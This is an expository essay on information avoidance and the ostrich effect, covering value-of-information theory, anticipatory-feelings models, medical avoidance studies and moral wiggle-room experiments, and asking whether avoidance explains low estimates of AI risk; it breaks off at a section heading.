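# Information avoidance and the ostrich effect: why people refuse threatening evidence, and whether refusal explains low estimates of AI risk

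## What information avoidance is and why it puzzles economists

Information avoidance is behaviour meant to prevent or delay getting information that is available but may be unwelcome. For example, people put off medical tests or leave bank statements unopened. Psychologists, medical researchers and economists all study it. It puzzles economists because their standard account of choice implies that nobody should turn down useful information that takes no money or effort to get.

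James Watson, who shared in the discovery of the structure of DNA, is a well-known case of information avoidance. In 2004 the founder of the sequencing company 454 asked him to be the first person to have his whole genome read. Watson says in an interview for Web of Stories that he agreed to let the company release everything except his gene for apolipoprotein E, because one version of that gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and his grandmother had had Alzheimer's. He reckoned that with two copies of the risky version he would probably be ill already, so he worried that he had one. He took the rest of the results in June 2007, at 79, and saw uses for them. If he had carried a hidden cystic fibrosis mutation, he could have warned his son. When the results showed a mutation in a breast cancer gene, he thought of notifying his nieces, until a geneticist told him that his variant was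 probably harmless.

Watson wanted to know about his genes in general but did not want to know this result. He may have dreaded it, or he may have wanted to keep it from strangers, and either motive could explain his request. According to MIT Technology Review's *James Watson's DNA Secrets Revealed or Not* (2007), he grew wary only after announcing the project, when he realised that the world might learn which disease genes he carried. Such requests are not unusual. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) opens with Watson and estimates that about 30% of people avoid medical information or probably would.

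### When not knowing counts as avoidance

Very little ignorance comes from avoiding information. In *Information Avoidance*, a long review of the economics and psychology, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) call avoidance "active" only if the person knows the information exists and either has free access to it or would turn it down even if access were free.

The requirement that a person know the information exists is easy to meet. A lecturer meets it by hearing that the student ratings are in, without knowing whether they are good. A person may also know roughly what the information says and still avoid it, as when an author whose paper a journal has rejected leaves the reviewers' comments unread.

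The condition about cost is much harder to check. A patient who declines an expensive test may fear the result or may just not want to pay for it, and Golman and colleagues add that some patients could use the price as an excuse, to themselves as well as to others. The clearest cases are those in which the test is free or people give something up to stay ignorant. The condition also rules out what economists call rational inattention, which is ignoring information because attention is scarce and has better uses. Someone who never opens a 300-page pension prospectus, for example, has probably decided that reading it isn't worth the time.

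### The forms it takes

Refusing to look is the most obvious method, but Golman and colleagues count as avoidance anything a person does, in action or in thought, to escape the conclusion an unbiased reading of the evidence would lead to. They sort the methods into four main forms, with experiments for each.

People can avoid information by declining to obtain it. In Eil and Rao (2011), participants either took an IQ test or were rated on their looks by other participants, and each then received a private hint about their final score. Those whose hint was disappointing asked for the final score less often, and some paid not to receive it.

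People can obtain information and then not pay attention to it. Brock and Balloun (1967) played recorded speeches through static, which listeners could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers pressed it more to hear a speech denying a link between smoking and cancer than to hear one asserting it, and nonsmokers did the opposite.

People can also read threatening evidence and explain it away. Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave negotiators the file of a legal case. Some learned which side they would argue before reading the file, and others only afterwards. All of them then predicted the judge's ruling and were paid if they were accurate. Those who had known their side while reading made far more biased predictions and more often failed to reach a settlement, which cost them money. Since everyone read the same file and was paid for accuracy, the bias most likely arose during the reading.

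People can also avoid information by forgetting it. Shu and Gino (2012) found that participants who had cheated on a paid task remembered less of a moral code they had seen, even when paid to remember it accurately.

A fifth method, self-handicapping, fits none of these headings well. Berglas and Jones (1978) gave some participants unsolvable questions, praised their results anyway, and offered them a choice of drugs before a second test. These participants were more likely than others to pick the drug that would impair their performance, and if they then scored badly, they would learn nothing about their ability.

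Explaining away unwelcome evidence is the form of avoidance that needs the most careful interpretation. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each camp thought the unwelcome study was the weaker one, and the two camps ended further apart than they began. Some of this may be avoidance, but Glaeser and Sunstein (2013) point out that people who handle evidence correctly can also divide in this way if they start from different beliefs, since a reader with good grounds for a view has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it. Finding an argument unconvincing is therefore much weaker evidence of avoidance than refusing to hear it.

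### Why free information cannot hurt a standard decision maker

In standard economics information is a means to better decisions and has no other value. A small example shows why, on that view, free information is never worth refusing. A woman has a 20% chance of an illness and must decide whether to accept treatment, which helps the ill a great deal and does the healthy a little harm. Her payoffs, on a scale that runs up to 100, are these:

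| | If healthy (80%) | If ill (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Treatment | 90 | 60 | 84 |

Without a test, her best choice is treatment, worth 84. Suppose a clinic offers a free test that is never wrong. If it shows she is healthy, she skips treatment and gets 100. If it shows she is ill, she takes the treatment and gets 60. Before she hears the result, her average is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. The 8-point difference is the value of information, which is how much better a person expects to do by learning something before choosing.

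The 8 points come entirely from the 80% chance of good news, which would save her 10 points of needless treatment. Bad news would change nothing she does, because she would have taken the treatment anyway. If her chance of illness were 10%, she would go untreated without a test, for an average of 90. The test would raise that to 96, and the whole gain would come from bad news, which would lead her to take the treatment. Without a test, she would switch from no treatment to treatment at a one in seven chance of illness, where the two are equally good.

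A less accurate test is less valuable, but its value never falls below zero. A test that is right nine times in ten, for both ill and healthy people, raises her average to 90. If the test is no more accurate than a coin toss, she ignores the result and takes the treatment, so her average stays at 84.

That last case contains the general argument. Whatever she would have done without the information she can still do with it. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, although Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson, and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey also anticipated it. Write *r* for the possible results, *a* for the acts open to her, *s* for the states she may be in, P for her probabilities and *u* for her payoffs. Good's inequality is then:

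Σ_r max_a Σ_s P(s, r) · u(a, s) ≥ max_a Σ_r Σ_s P(s, r) · u(a, s)

On the left she picks the best act for each result, while on the right she picks one act for all of them. The left side can never be smaller, because a sum of maximums is always at least as large as the maximum of the sums. With the perfect test, the healthy result contributes 80 if she goes untreated and 72 if she takes treatment, and the ill result contributes 0 if untreated and 12 if treated. Choosing separately gives 80 + 12 = 92, and choosing once gives the larger of 80 + 0 and 72 + 12, which is 84.

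The theorem is about the average outcome as she judges it beforehand, so a faulty test can still send a particular ill person home untreated. Philosophers have also found cases where the theorem may fail altogether. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer whose glance is accurate only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those three are even, so a bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar looks attractive, but it loses. Wherever the hand points, looking first leads the observer to buy the losing bet. The example depends on an observer who can't tell exactly what evidence he has received. Philosophers dispute whether that description is right, and a patient reading a test result is not normally in that position.

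For ordinary refusals, then, the weak assumptions are three simpler ones: that beliefs do not themselves please or hurt, that nobody else reacts to what a person knows, and that paying attention takes no time or effort.

Each is easy to break. Suppose that hearing the word "ill" brings misery worth 50 points, and that good news brings no matching relief. The test now averages 92 − 0.2 × 50 = 82, which is less than 84, and she does better to refuse it. Replace the misery with an insurer who reads her file and charges her the equivalent of 50 points if she is ill, and the average is again 82. Or let the result cause no pain and reach no one else, but let the visit to the clinic cost her 10 points of time and trouble. That makes 82 too. An onlooker sees the same refusal in all three cases and cannot tell from it which story is true. (The costly visit would not count as active avoidance, since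 she would take the test if it really were free.)

Standard economic theory has long allowed that ignorance can be useful in dealings with other people. Golman and colleagues give the example, from Thomas Schelling, of a union leader who does not ask the members whether they would accept management's first offer, and who bargains better for not knowing. The theory does not account for a person who refuses free and useful information when no one else is involved. It also does not account for the reverse, and Eliaz and Schotter (2010) found people willing to pay for information that could not have changed their decision.

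### The origin of the "ostrich effect"

The popular name for information avoidance, the "ostrich effect", comes from finance. Galai and Sade (2006), in *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields*, found that Israeli government treasury bills, which an investor can sell at any time, paid more than bank deposits that carried the same risk and locked the money up. Investors normally accept a lower return for the freedom to sell, so one would expect the deposits to pay more. Taxes, risk and trading costs did not account for the gap, which widened in uncertain periods. Galai and Sade proposed that investors accepted the lower return on deposits to avoid the steady flow of market news that comes with a tradable asset. They had already used the term in a working paper of July 2003, where they defined it by what ostriches "are believed to" do, namely treat a risky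 situation as if it did not exist.

Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, redefined the term as "avoiding exposing oneself to information that one fears will cause psychological discomfort". Galai and Sade had inferred a preference for ignorance from the returns on two assets. Karlsson and colleagues instead studied how people's decisions to look at information depend on the news they have already heard. For example, an investor who learns from the evening news that the market fell, but does not yet know how her own shares did, can choose to find out now or later. The ostrich effect, in this sense, is looking at information less when it is likely to be bad. They reported this pattern in the account log-ins of Scandinavian and American investors.

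The later meaning is the usual one now, and it is narrower than information avoidance. It requires a comparison. A person who never checks her account, in good markets or bad, may be avoiding information but shows no ostrich effect. (Real ostriches do not bury their heads, as Karlsson and colleagues note. A threatened hen on the nest presses her neck flat along the ground and blends in.)

### From test results to estimates of AI risk

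Refusing information also affects what people continue to believe. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The woman in the example had a prior of 20%. If she takes the test, which is right nine times in ten, her posterior is about 69% after a positive result and just under 3% after a negative one. If she refuses the test, she stays at 20%.

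Evidence can be an argument as well as a laboratory result. An AI risk argument is a line of reasoning that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives for such a catastrophe, sometimes called P(doom). One explanation for low risk estimates is that the people who give them have avoided the arguments, much as an investor avoids checking a falling portfolio. Whether this explanation is right depends on whether people avoid threatening information to protect their feelings or for other, often sensible, reasons. It also depends on whether avoiding the information leaves their estimate of the threat too low.

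## The view that people refuse information to protect how they feel

People dread an operation for weeks beforehand and enjoy a holiday they have only booked. Economists call this anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress a person feels now because of what she believes about the future. The standard account leaves it out and assumes that she cares only about what actually happens to her. If these feelings matter to her, a medical test both guides her treatment and changes how she feels from the day she hears the result until the illness appears or fails to appear.

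People who hold this view think refusing a test can be reasonable. Someone who fears an illness for ten years is worse off during those years whether or not the illness comes, and in their review Golman and colleagues count such feelings as a legitimate part of a person's welfare. Refusal does not require self-deception either. Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, models a patient who knows the true odds of illness, understands every result and always makes the choice that is best for her, which is sometimes to turn down a free and useful test.

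### Why bad news can outweigh good news

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the standard theory of choice to people who have feelings about an outcome before they know it. Kőszegi's patient is an application of their theory. Information cannot make a rational person more pessimistic on average. If a woman gives herself a 50% chance of being healthy, a perfect test is equally likely to raise that to 100% or lower it to 0%, so her average belief stays at 50%. The theory therefore has to explain why she would expect to feel worse after the test.

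A person's comfort need not be proportional to her believed chance of being healthy. Suppose it equals the square root of that chance, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 50%, her comfort is 0.71. Good news would raise it by 0.29, to 1, and bad news would lower it by 0.71, to 0. She considers the two results equally likely, so her expected comfort after the test is 0.50, which is 0.21 lower than before. She therefore refuses the test unless its practical benefit, measured on the same scale, is larger than 0.21.

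Everything depends on the shape of the curve. Here are three people with the same beliefs and different feelings, where *p* is the believed chance of being healthy:

| Comfort | Without the test | After the test, on average | Effect of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*p* | 0.71 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| *p* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| *p*² | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |

The square root curve is steep at the bottom and flat at the top, a shape mathematicians call concave. Someone with these feelings lives on scraps of hope. Going from no chance of health to a 10% chance adds 0.32 to her comfort, while going from 90% to certainty adds only 0.05. The squared curve has the opposite shape, convex, and belongs to someone who cannot rest until she has the all-clear. Her last ten points of certainty add 0.19 and her first ten add 0.01. She would take the test even if it had no practical use. For the person in the middle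 row, feelings cancel out and any practical benefit settles the matter. In general, if *u* is comfort and *B* is the practical benefit, a person refuses a perfect test when

u(p) − [p · u(1) + (1 − p) · u(0)] > B

Kőszegi argues that the first shape is more likely among people who have stopped looking. Someone with plenty of chances to learn about her health keeps learning as long as news makes her feel better on average, and stops when she reaches beliefs at which it no longer does. The curve is therefore more likely to be concave around the beliefs at which she stops.

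### Which tests a frightened patient refuses

Anxiety does not excuse every kind of refusal. In Kőszegi's model the patient's future health depends on her diagnosis and on whether her treatment suits it. Write *s* for the health she will reach with the right treatment, *l* for the health she loses by choosing a treatment blindly, and E for an average over the possible diagnoses. She refuses the diagnosis when

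u(E[s − l]) > E[u(s)]

The left side is her comfort if she does not know, which already accounts for the chance that she is getting the wrong treatment. The right side is her average comfort if she finds out and gets the right treatment.

A patient will take some tests no matter how frightened she is. She will take a test if treating herself without a diagnosis would leave her worse off, on average, than getting the worst diagnosis and treating it properly, because ignorance then offers no comfort. She also never avoids a test for something doctors can cure completely. Diarrhoea may come from food poisoning or a stomach virus, but she will recover either way, so neither result is bad news. Anxiety also cannot explain why people neglect precautions that reveal nothing about their health, such as sunscreen or hard hats.

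The most surprising limit on this view is that anxiety may not deter people from learning small news. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, and on a straight line good and bad news cancel out. On the square root curve, starting at 50%, a weak test that moves her belief to 45% or 55% lowers her average comfort by 0.0009. A test that moves it to 40% or 60% lowers her comfort by 0.0036, four times as much for news twice as large. The perfect test moves her belief ten times as far as the weak one, and the reduction in comfort is more than 200 times as large. If the benefit of better treatment shrinks only in proportion to the news, it must outweigh the lost comfort when the news is small enough. Kőszegi concludes that anxiety can keep patients away only in serious cases, whereas a worse symptom is usually thought to be a better reason to see a doctor. A woman may be too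 afraid to ask about a lump in her breast but quite willing to ask about an equally annoying inflammation that is very unlikely to be cancer.

Some evidence fits this view. Kőszegi cites a 1995 review by Caplan in which women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a professional than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. In a New Zealand study, women with a family history of breast cancer also tended to wait longer. Fear would explain both findings, though in the first, the long wait may be part of why the symptoms got worse. Kőszegi calls fear a very plausible motive but does not claim to have proved it.

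Kőszegi proves that a frightened patient will see either the best doctor she can find or none, under some extra assumptions about her fears and the value of treatment. She will not pick a bad doctor in order to hear less, because a slightly better doctor offers a small amount of extra information, and a patient who can face a diagnosis at all will want it.

### Avoiding the question as well as the answer

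The curved-feelings theory fits some behavior badly. With the square root curve, news that has no practical use is unwelcome however likely it is to be good. A woman who is 95% sure that she is healthy would still rather not hear, although hearing would lower how good she expects to feel by only 0.02. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) raised this objection to models of anticipation, because people who expect good news often rush to get it. The theory also has trouble explaining why the rejected author leaves her reviewers' comments unread. If she already has a fair idea of what they say, reading them would make her beliefs only slightly worse.

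Golman and Loewenstein (2018), in *Information Gaps*, add attention to the theory. An information gap is a question that a person is aware of and cannot answer for certain. How she feels depends on what she believes about the question and also on how much she thinks about it. Finding something out draws attention to it, at least for a while, because news is surprising. People therefore avoid information about questions they dislike thinking about, even when they do not expect the answer to be any worse than what they already believe. (Karlsson and colleagues built a related effect into their model of investors.)

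Curiosity, by contrast, makes people seek information. Not knowing the answer to a question is unpleasant, and the more a person thinks about the question, the more she wants to settle it. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the conflict with an employee deciding whether to read her manager's evaluation of her. Some invented numbers show how either choice could be better for her. Suppose the evaluation finds either one fault, worth −2 to her, or several, worth −4, with equal chances. For each unit of attention she gives the question, she feels the average of the two values once and loses a further point from not knowing. Reading the evaluation ends the uncertainty but adds one unit of attention. In the last row, the evaluation is favourable and the two possible values are +2 and +4.

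| | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bad evaluation, seldom on her mind | 1 × (−3 − 1) = −4 | 2 × (−3) = −6 |
| Bad evaluation, constantly on her mind | 4 × (−3 − 1) = −16 | 5 × (−3) = −15 |
| Good evaluation, seldom on her mind | 1 × (3 − 1) = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

She always reads the good evaluation, and she reads the bad one unless she can mostly forget about it. These feelings follow a straight line, so her choice doesn't depend on the curvature that produced the result in the earlier example.

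Golman and colleagues tested the theory in five online experiments with 2,361 people. Two of the experiments used picture riddles, which people have no reason to dread. Participants who had failed the last riddle could click to see the solution, but they didn't know how many clicks it would take, and solving the riddle could no longer earn them anything. A theory based only on hope and dread gives them no reason to click. In one group, most people had missed a $2 bonus only because of this riddle, and they clicked 5.7 times on average. In the other group, most people had failed other riddles too, and they clicked 4.3 times on average. In the second experiment, people clicked more if the offer came immediately than if it came the next day.

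Another experiment tested whether people are less willing to seek bad news. The researchers gave 498 people a test of recognising emotions in photographs, with mostly easy photographs for some and mostly hard ones for others. Each person then saw two possible scores, 20 points apart, and could find out which was theirs by doing three minutes of dull unpaid work. When both scores were above average, 66% started the work. When both were below average, 46% did. Both groups stood to gain roughly the same amount of information, so the gap suggests that people look less when they will not like what they find. However, some of those who had struggled with the hard test may have been tired of the exercise, and nearly half of the people who could get only bad news still started the work.

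### Three motives for wanting to know

In the most widely used summary of these ideas, *How people decide what they want to know* (2020), the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that people consider whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding of the world. Each consideration can count for or against seeking the information, and people weigh them differently. On this account, people avoid information when they expect it to do more harm than good, and protecting their mood is one reason among several. Someone may dread a diagnosis and still ask for it because she has a family to plan for or wants to understand her symptoms.

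Kelly and Sharot (2021) tested the account in five studies, published as *Individual differences in information-seeking*. Participants judged how useful information would be, how they would feel on learning it, and how often they thought about the subject. All three judgements helped explain what they chose to learn. People differed in how much weight they gave each one, and these weights stayed fairly stable over time and were related to symptoms of poor mental health. The result supports a modest form of the mood view, since expected feelings mattered even after allowing for usefulness. The third measure may not capture a wish to understand. How often a person thinks about a subject is close to what Golman and Loewenstein mean by attention, so the finding fits their theory about as well. The studies also relied on participants' own reports of how they expected to feel, and someone who has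 already decided not to look may give dread as the reason.

### What the mood view predicts

If people refuse information to protect their feelings, they should refuse more when they dread the news more. The possible answer has to be bad enough to matter, and the person must still have some hope to lose. On the square root curve, a perfectly accurate test with no practical use lowers comfort by 0.05 when the chance of health is 90%, and by 0.21 when it is 50%. The loss is largest, at 0.25, when the chance of health is 25%, and it falls to 0.09 for someone with a 1% chance, who has little comfort left to lose. In information-gap theory, by contrast, worse answers always make looking less attractive.

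Refusal should also be more common when nobody can do anything about bad news, since no practical benefit then offsets the distress. In their review, Golman and colleagues describe a study in which Yaniv, Benador and Sagi (2004) asked people whether they would want a test for a disease. Between 33% and 47% wanted it when no treatment was available, compared with between 80% and 93% when there was one. The standard account also predicts this large difference, because a test that cannot change anyone's treatment has little practical value, so even a small inconvenience is enough to put people off. In the same study, how common the disease was made no difference to how many people wanted the test, which counts against a theory about dread unless hope and worry offset each other or people differ so much that the effect was lost.

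Ferrer and colleagues (2015) found that people who expected bad news to devastate them, or who expected to be unable to cope with it, were less willing to learn their risk of a fatal disease. This pattern did not appear among people who believed they could reduce the risk. The result is stronger evidence because the mood view predicts it, while the standard account, which gives expected devastation no role, does not.

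The mood view's last prediction is that a person may refuse early news that she would accept later, because she would have to live with it for longer before the event. Suppose the woman with the square root curve loses about 0.21 in comfort for every year she knows, and the test has a fixed practical benefit of 1. She would take it four years before the illness could appear, when she would lose about 0.83 in total, but refuse it five years before, when she would lose about 1.04. Someone with the squared curve would want the news as early as possible. In the standard account, early information is always at least as good as late information, because a person can wait before acting on it.

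The arithmetic depends on distress lasting, and sometimes it fades. Smith and colleagues (2009) followed people after an operation that left them with an opening in the abdomen for waste. Those who knew the opening was permanent grew happier over six months, until they were about as happy as the general population. Those who might have it reversed started out slightly happier but became steadily less happy. The study did not examine whether people refuse information, but it suggests that they can get used to bad news more easily than to uncertainty. The mood view explains a refusal by how a person expects to feel, but that expectation may be wrong, and a woman who puts off a test for years to avoid distress may suffer more of it as a result.

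### Whether the view can fail

One obvious objection is that a theory with a free choice of curve can fit any behavior. A concave curve fits a patient who refuses the test, and a convex one fits a patient who asks for it. If she refuses when her chance of being healthy is 25% but asks when it is 75%, a curve that starts out concave and ends up convex fits both choices. Suppose her comfort equals 4(*p* − ½)³ + ½, where *p* is her chance of being healthy. At 25%, her comfort is 0.44 without the test and her expected comfort with it is 0.25, while at 75% the figures are 0.56 and 0.75. A curve chosen to match her decisions doesn't explain them. The founders of the approach took this problem seriously. In *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, a lecture looking back on his work, Caplin (2011) recalled that he "became obsessed with testability".

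The complaint is fair when someone infers the curve from a single choice and then uses it to explain that same choice. It loses most of its force when the same curve must also predict other choices. A researcher who infers from one refusal that a woman's comfort follows the square root curve must then expect her to accept the test once its practical benefit passes 0.21, and to become more reluctant the earlier the news would come. Some of Kőszegi's results do not depend on the curve. If patients often turned down free, painless tests for conditions they knew were completely curable, that would contradict his model whatever the curve's shape.

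Information-gap theory faces a similar problem, because it is hard to know outside a laboratory how much attention a person is paying to a question. Golman and colleagues addressed this in experiments by changing things that should affect attention. One of the differences they found could easily be due to chance. After an emotion-recognition test, 46% of people chose to learn their score when the offer came soon afterwards, compared with 37% when it came a day later. The difference was clearer only among people who responded quickly.

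Most of the evidence, including Eil and Rao's experiment on intelligence and looks, suggests that people with a high opinion of themselves are keener to get new information. Two other theories in this family predict the opposite. Bénabou and Tirole (2002) and Kőszegi (2006) each modeled people who care about their opinion of themselves, and both models imply that those with a low opinion should be keener. The reasoning is sensible, since new information might correct a low opinion, while people who think well of themselves have a belief worth keeping.

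## The view that people refuse information for other reasons

Many refusals of information have little to do with how the news would make a person feel, which is where every theory in the last section begins. An editor who has the authors' names removed from the papers she judges turns down free information to be fair. In *Homo ignorans* (2016), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel use the term deliberate ignorance for any conscious choice not to know, whatever the motive, and they classify these choices by their benefit to the person. Some people want to avoid distress or regret, as the mood view says. Others want to keep a surprise, to perform better (a runner may not want to hear her rivals' times), to gain an advantage over someone or escape responsibility, to judge impartially, or to limit how much information they have to deal with.

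A list of possible motives doesn't show how common each one is. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, in the meta-analysis by Offer and colleagues, a team that includes Hertwig. They combined 92 studies and six survey datasets, with 564,497 people in 25 countries. (A single American study of HIV testing supplied about 366,000 of them.) Their overall estimate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of 26.5% to 34.1%. The rates for particular diseases are much less certain:

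| Disease | Avoid information or probably would | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

The Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies with a total of 251 people, and its interval is so wide that the figure is almost uninformative. The rates also combine actions with intentions, since some studies counted people who refused a test or never came back for the result, and others counted people who told an interviewer they would rather not know.

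### What goes with refusal

Offer and colleagues also looked at which people avoid information. They reported each relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. Self-efficacy here is a person's confidence that she can manage her health, and fatalism is the belief that what she does makes no difference.

| Predictor | Average correlation with avoidance | Range across studies | Number of estimates |
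|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived stigma | 0.36 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 3 |
| Self-efficacy | −0.28 | −0.47 to −0.10 | 12 |
| Information overload | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 12 |
| Trust in the medical system | −0.25 | −0.73 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Fatalism | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.32 | 12 |
| Anxiety | 0.14 | −0.25 to 0.67 | 19 |
| Perceived threat | 0.00 | −0.42 to 0.28 | 19 |

This table is the strongest evidence for the rival view. People avoid medical information more when they expect others to judge them, when they already have more information than they can handle, when they distrust the source, and when they doubt they could do anything with the answer. A calm person could have any of these reasons to refuse. Anxiety, the predictor closest to the motive the mood view proposes, predicts avoidance less strongly than any of them, and perceived threat does not predict it. Offer and colleagues warn against explaining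 avoidance by people's character when their circumstances may explain it better.

None of these relationships is strong. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation two measures have in common, is about 13% for stigma and 2% for anxiety. The stigma figure also comes from only three studies with 1,782 people. Low self-efficacy fits both views, since a woman who doubts she could cope with a diagnosis has more reason to dread it and less use for it.

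### Why threat does not predict refusal

If dread were the main reason people refuse information, we would expect those who feel more threatened by a disease to avoid information about it more often. Offer and colleagues found no such relationship on average across 32,510 people. They calculated that the data were about 16 times as probable if the average correlation was zero as if it was not, which is evidence that there is no average relationship rather than just a failure to detect one.

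The individual correlations ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, so the average of zero may combine strong effects in opposite directions. The communication researcher Kim Witte's theory of fear would explain how threat could push some people towards information and others away from it. In her theory, frightened people who believe they can control a danger try to do so, which may include finding out more. Those who see no way to control it try to control their fear instead, for instance by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

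One of the studies in the meta-analysis used this theory. Vrinten, Boniface and colleagues (2017), in *Does psychosocial stress exacerbate avoidant responses to cancer information*, analysed interviews with 1,258 people in England aged 58 to 70. Among those with no fear of cancer, 13% avoided reading, watching or talking about it, compared with 24% of those with moderate fear and 35% of those with high fear. Among the most fearful, 40% of people under high stress avoided the subject, compared with 29% under low stress, which makes sense if stress uses up the capacity to cope. These large differences are associated with fear, which is different from perceived threat, since a smoker can rate her risk of lung cancer as high and still feel calm about it.

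The usefulness of a test can also hide the effect of dread. For the woman in the first section who had to decide about treatment, a perfect test would be worth 0.6 points if her chance of illness were 1%, and 6 points if it were 10%. On the square root curve, the comfort she would lose by taking the test also grows about tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05. Her reasons to test and to refuse grow together, so her choice may stay the same. A researcher studying people like her would then find no link between threat and refusal, even though dread is the only thing that could make them refuse.

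Most of the studies (87%) were also observational, and people usually rated the threat themselves. A man who avoids programmes about cancer may rate his risk as low because he has heard little about it. Avoidance would then be lowering perceived threat while perceived threat was increasing avoidance. A better test would change how threatened people feel and then offer them the information.

So the result is evidence against the idea that people generally avoid information more as they feel more threatened, but it is only weak evidence against the narrower idea that people who feel both threatened and helpless avoid it more.

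### When knowledge creates obligations

In strategic ignorance, a person stays uninformed because of what the information would oblige him to do or what others would do about it. For example, a man who learns that he has HIV may have to tell his partner, and some people may treat him worse if they find out. He can put off both problems by not taking the test. This motive would explain why stigma is the strongest predictor in the meta-analysis, although shame would explain it too.

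The best-known experiments on strategic ignorance involve small sums of money. In a study published in 2007, Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked people to choose between two options that paid both them and a stranger. There were two equally likely versions of the game:

| | Version 1: chooser / stranger | Version 2: chooser / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
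| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In both versions of the choice, option A pays the chooser a dollar more than the alternative. Choosing it costs the stranger four dollars in version 1 and nothing in version 2. When people were told they were in version 1, 74% gave up the extra dollar. Others weren't told which version they were in but could find out by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of them never clicked. Among everyone in version 1 who was offered the button, only 37% gave up the dollar, half the share among people who were told.

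Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people avoided the information only because clicking takes a little effort. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that did not. Everyone had to open one of them, so looking took no more effort than not looking. Fair choices still fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of people chose not to look. The experiment had only 54 students, half of whom made choices, but the result has held up in larger samples. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled experiments of this kind with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. Being able to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

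It is harder to show that people stay ignorant in order to have an excuse. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by members of the same team, compares people who asked for the information with people who received it without asking. Those who asked were seven points more likely to make the altruistic choice. If people failed to ask only because they weren't paying attention, the two groups should have behaved alike. The team takes the gap as a sign that some people value ignorance as an excuse to be selfish. But people who don't care about the stranger have no use for the information either, and they would produce the same gap without needing an excuse.

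Other people seem to accept ignorance as an excuse. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which staying ignorant could protect a person from blame. People are also more willing to seek information when it is less likely to make them feel obliged to act.

### When attention is costly

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured how much of this avoidance is excuse-making. They had some people choose between options that affected two strangers but not themselves. These people had no selfish choice to excuse, so wanting to look good could only have led them to find out more. In four studies, most of the avoidance remained. Exley and Kessler attribute 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game to people protecting their image.

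They then removed other motives. In one version, the two strangers' interests never conflicted and neither possible state of affairs was better than the other, so there was no bad news to fear. In the last version, people had to say whether they wanted to look before they could do anything else. Here is what happened in the study that included all four versions:

| Version of the game | Did not look |
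|---|---|
| The chooser's own money is at stake | 65% |
| Only two strangers' money is at stake | 52% |
| The same, with no conflict and no bad news | 45% |
| The same, and people must first choose whether to look | 20% |

The largest drop in avoidance came from rearranging the screen, which cut the share of people who went without the information by more than half, even though they had no more to gain from it and no less to fear. Exley and Kessler suspect laziness, inattention and confusion. Indifference is less likely, because when they told people the payments outright, 92% chose the option that was better for the stranger whose earnings depended on the choice. Removing the bad news lowered avoidance by only seven points, or ten when they combined two of their studies, and some of that drop may have come from people who disliked having to favour one stranger over another.

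Attention has a smaller role in other experiments. Larson and Capra's students also had to choose whether to look, and about half still refused. Grossman and Hua report that people easily overcome a default of ignorance once ignorance stops being useful as an excuse, which is hard to reconcile with the 45% in the table. In 14 studies of the game, the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, and much of that variation has no agreed explanation. Exley and Kessler do establish that a large amount of apparent avoidance can arise even when people have no motive to avoid information.

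Medical information is often easy to ignore in the same way, since a patient who does nothing usually learns nothing. It is also far more complicated than a game with two options. Jaaniste, Mohammed and Cowan (2025), in *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child*, describe parents of seriously ill children, who have to absorb test results, treatment options, medications and a prognosis under severe stress, which further reduces how much they can take in. Such a parent may put off a conversation to finish dealing with the previous one. Jaaniste and colleagues say that clinicians sometimes mistake this for denial. Their account rests largely on theory and clinical experience, because hardly anyone has measured avoidance in these parents. The correlation between overload and avoidance in the meta-analysis is consistent with it.

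People who refuse information because their attention is limited are not avoiding it in the strict sense, but surveys usually cannot distinguish them from people who are. Someone who says she would rather not hear about her cancer risk may be frightened, or she may have already heard about many other risks that month. If many people in the meta-analysis refused for the second reason, the 30% figure overestimates information avoidance in the strict sense.

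### Regret and suspense

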